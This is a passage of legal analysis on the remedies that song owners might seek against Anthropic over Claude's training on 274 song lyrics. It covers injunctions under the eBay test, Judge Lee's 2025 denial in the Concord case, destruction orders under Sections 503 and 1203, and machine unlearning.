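Withdrawing Claude for one day could cost Anthropic about $185 million, nearly four times the song owners' entire claim. The effect of an injunction would depend on its terms. Anthropic could probably obey an order to keep the lyrics of 274 known songs out of future training by filtering for them, but an order to stop offering every model trained on those lyrics could shut down most of its business.

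Copyright owners who win do not automatically get an injunction. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2011) says courts "may" grant one on reasonable terms, and the owners would have to satisfy the four-part *eBay* test, which includes showing irreparable harm. The Ninth Circuit no longer presumes such harm in copyright cases.

A 1988 Ninth Circuit decision, *Abend v. MCA*, also favors Anthropic. The court found that Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* infringed the copyright in a short story, but it thought an injunction would be unjust because so much of the film's success came from other people's work. It preferred to compensate the story's owner with money. Anthropic could make the same argument against an injunction on a model trained on billions of texts.

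### The March 2025 refusal

In the first Concord suit, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics in future training while the case continued. Judge Lee refused, which shows what the song owners would need to do better.

The publishers' first problem was that their injunction request went beyond the roughly 500 listed works to potentially "hundreds of thousands" of songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic said that excluding an undefined amount of unknown material would be "virtually impossible", Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025) reports. The judge called the request "elusive and poorly defined" and saw "no manageable process" for enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats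 Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025).

The Presley owners can largely avoid this problem by giving Anthropic the words of 274 songs.

The publishers also failed to prove irreparable harm. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers' evidence of damaged reputations came mainly from Claude's replies, which the agreement on guardrails already covered, and they had no evidence of lost deals or worse terms in existing markets. The judge acknowledged that artists value control over their work, but she wrote that accepting the publishers' argument on that record would imply "automatic entitlement to injunctive relief in all copyright cases", as Barry Sookman quotes her.

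Her reasoning about licenses is the hardest for the Presley owners to overcome. If other AI developers were buying training licenses, she wrote, money could compensate for any harm to the market for those licenses. The owners would do better to show a harm that a fee cannot repair, such as Claude attributing altered versions of well-known lyrics to Presley.

### Orders to destroy copies or models

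Under Section 503, the judge could order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. The House committee wanted courts to avoid "needless waste". Deleting stored lyrics would waste very little, but deleting a model would also destroy everything it had learned from lawful sources.

Counts II and III offer a separate route because section 1203 lets a judge who finds a violation order the destruction or "remedial modification" of a product involved in it. The owners could ask for changes to Anthropic's crawler or text-extraction software, which would be easier to justify than destroying Claude. For an order against Claude itself, they would have to show that the model was involved in the violation and not merely a result of it.

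A judge might also consider machine unlearning, which covers techniques for removing the influence of particular texts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Li argues in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* that the main obstacle is legal, because courts lack clear and manageable terms for such an order. That may be too optimistic about the technology, since researchers have recovered information that unlearning was supposed to have removed. With only 274 songs, however, the parties could at least test whether the lyrics were still in the model.
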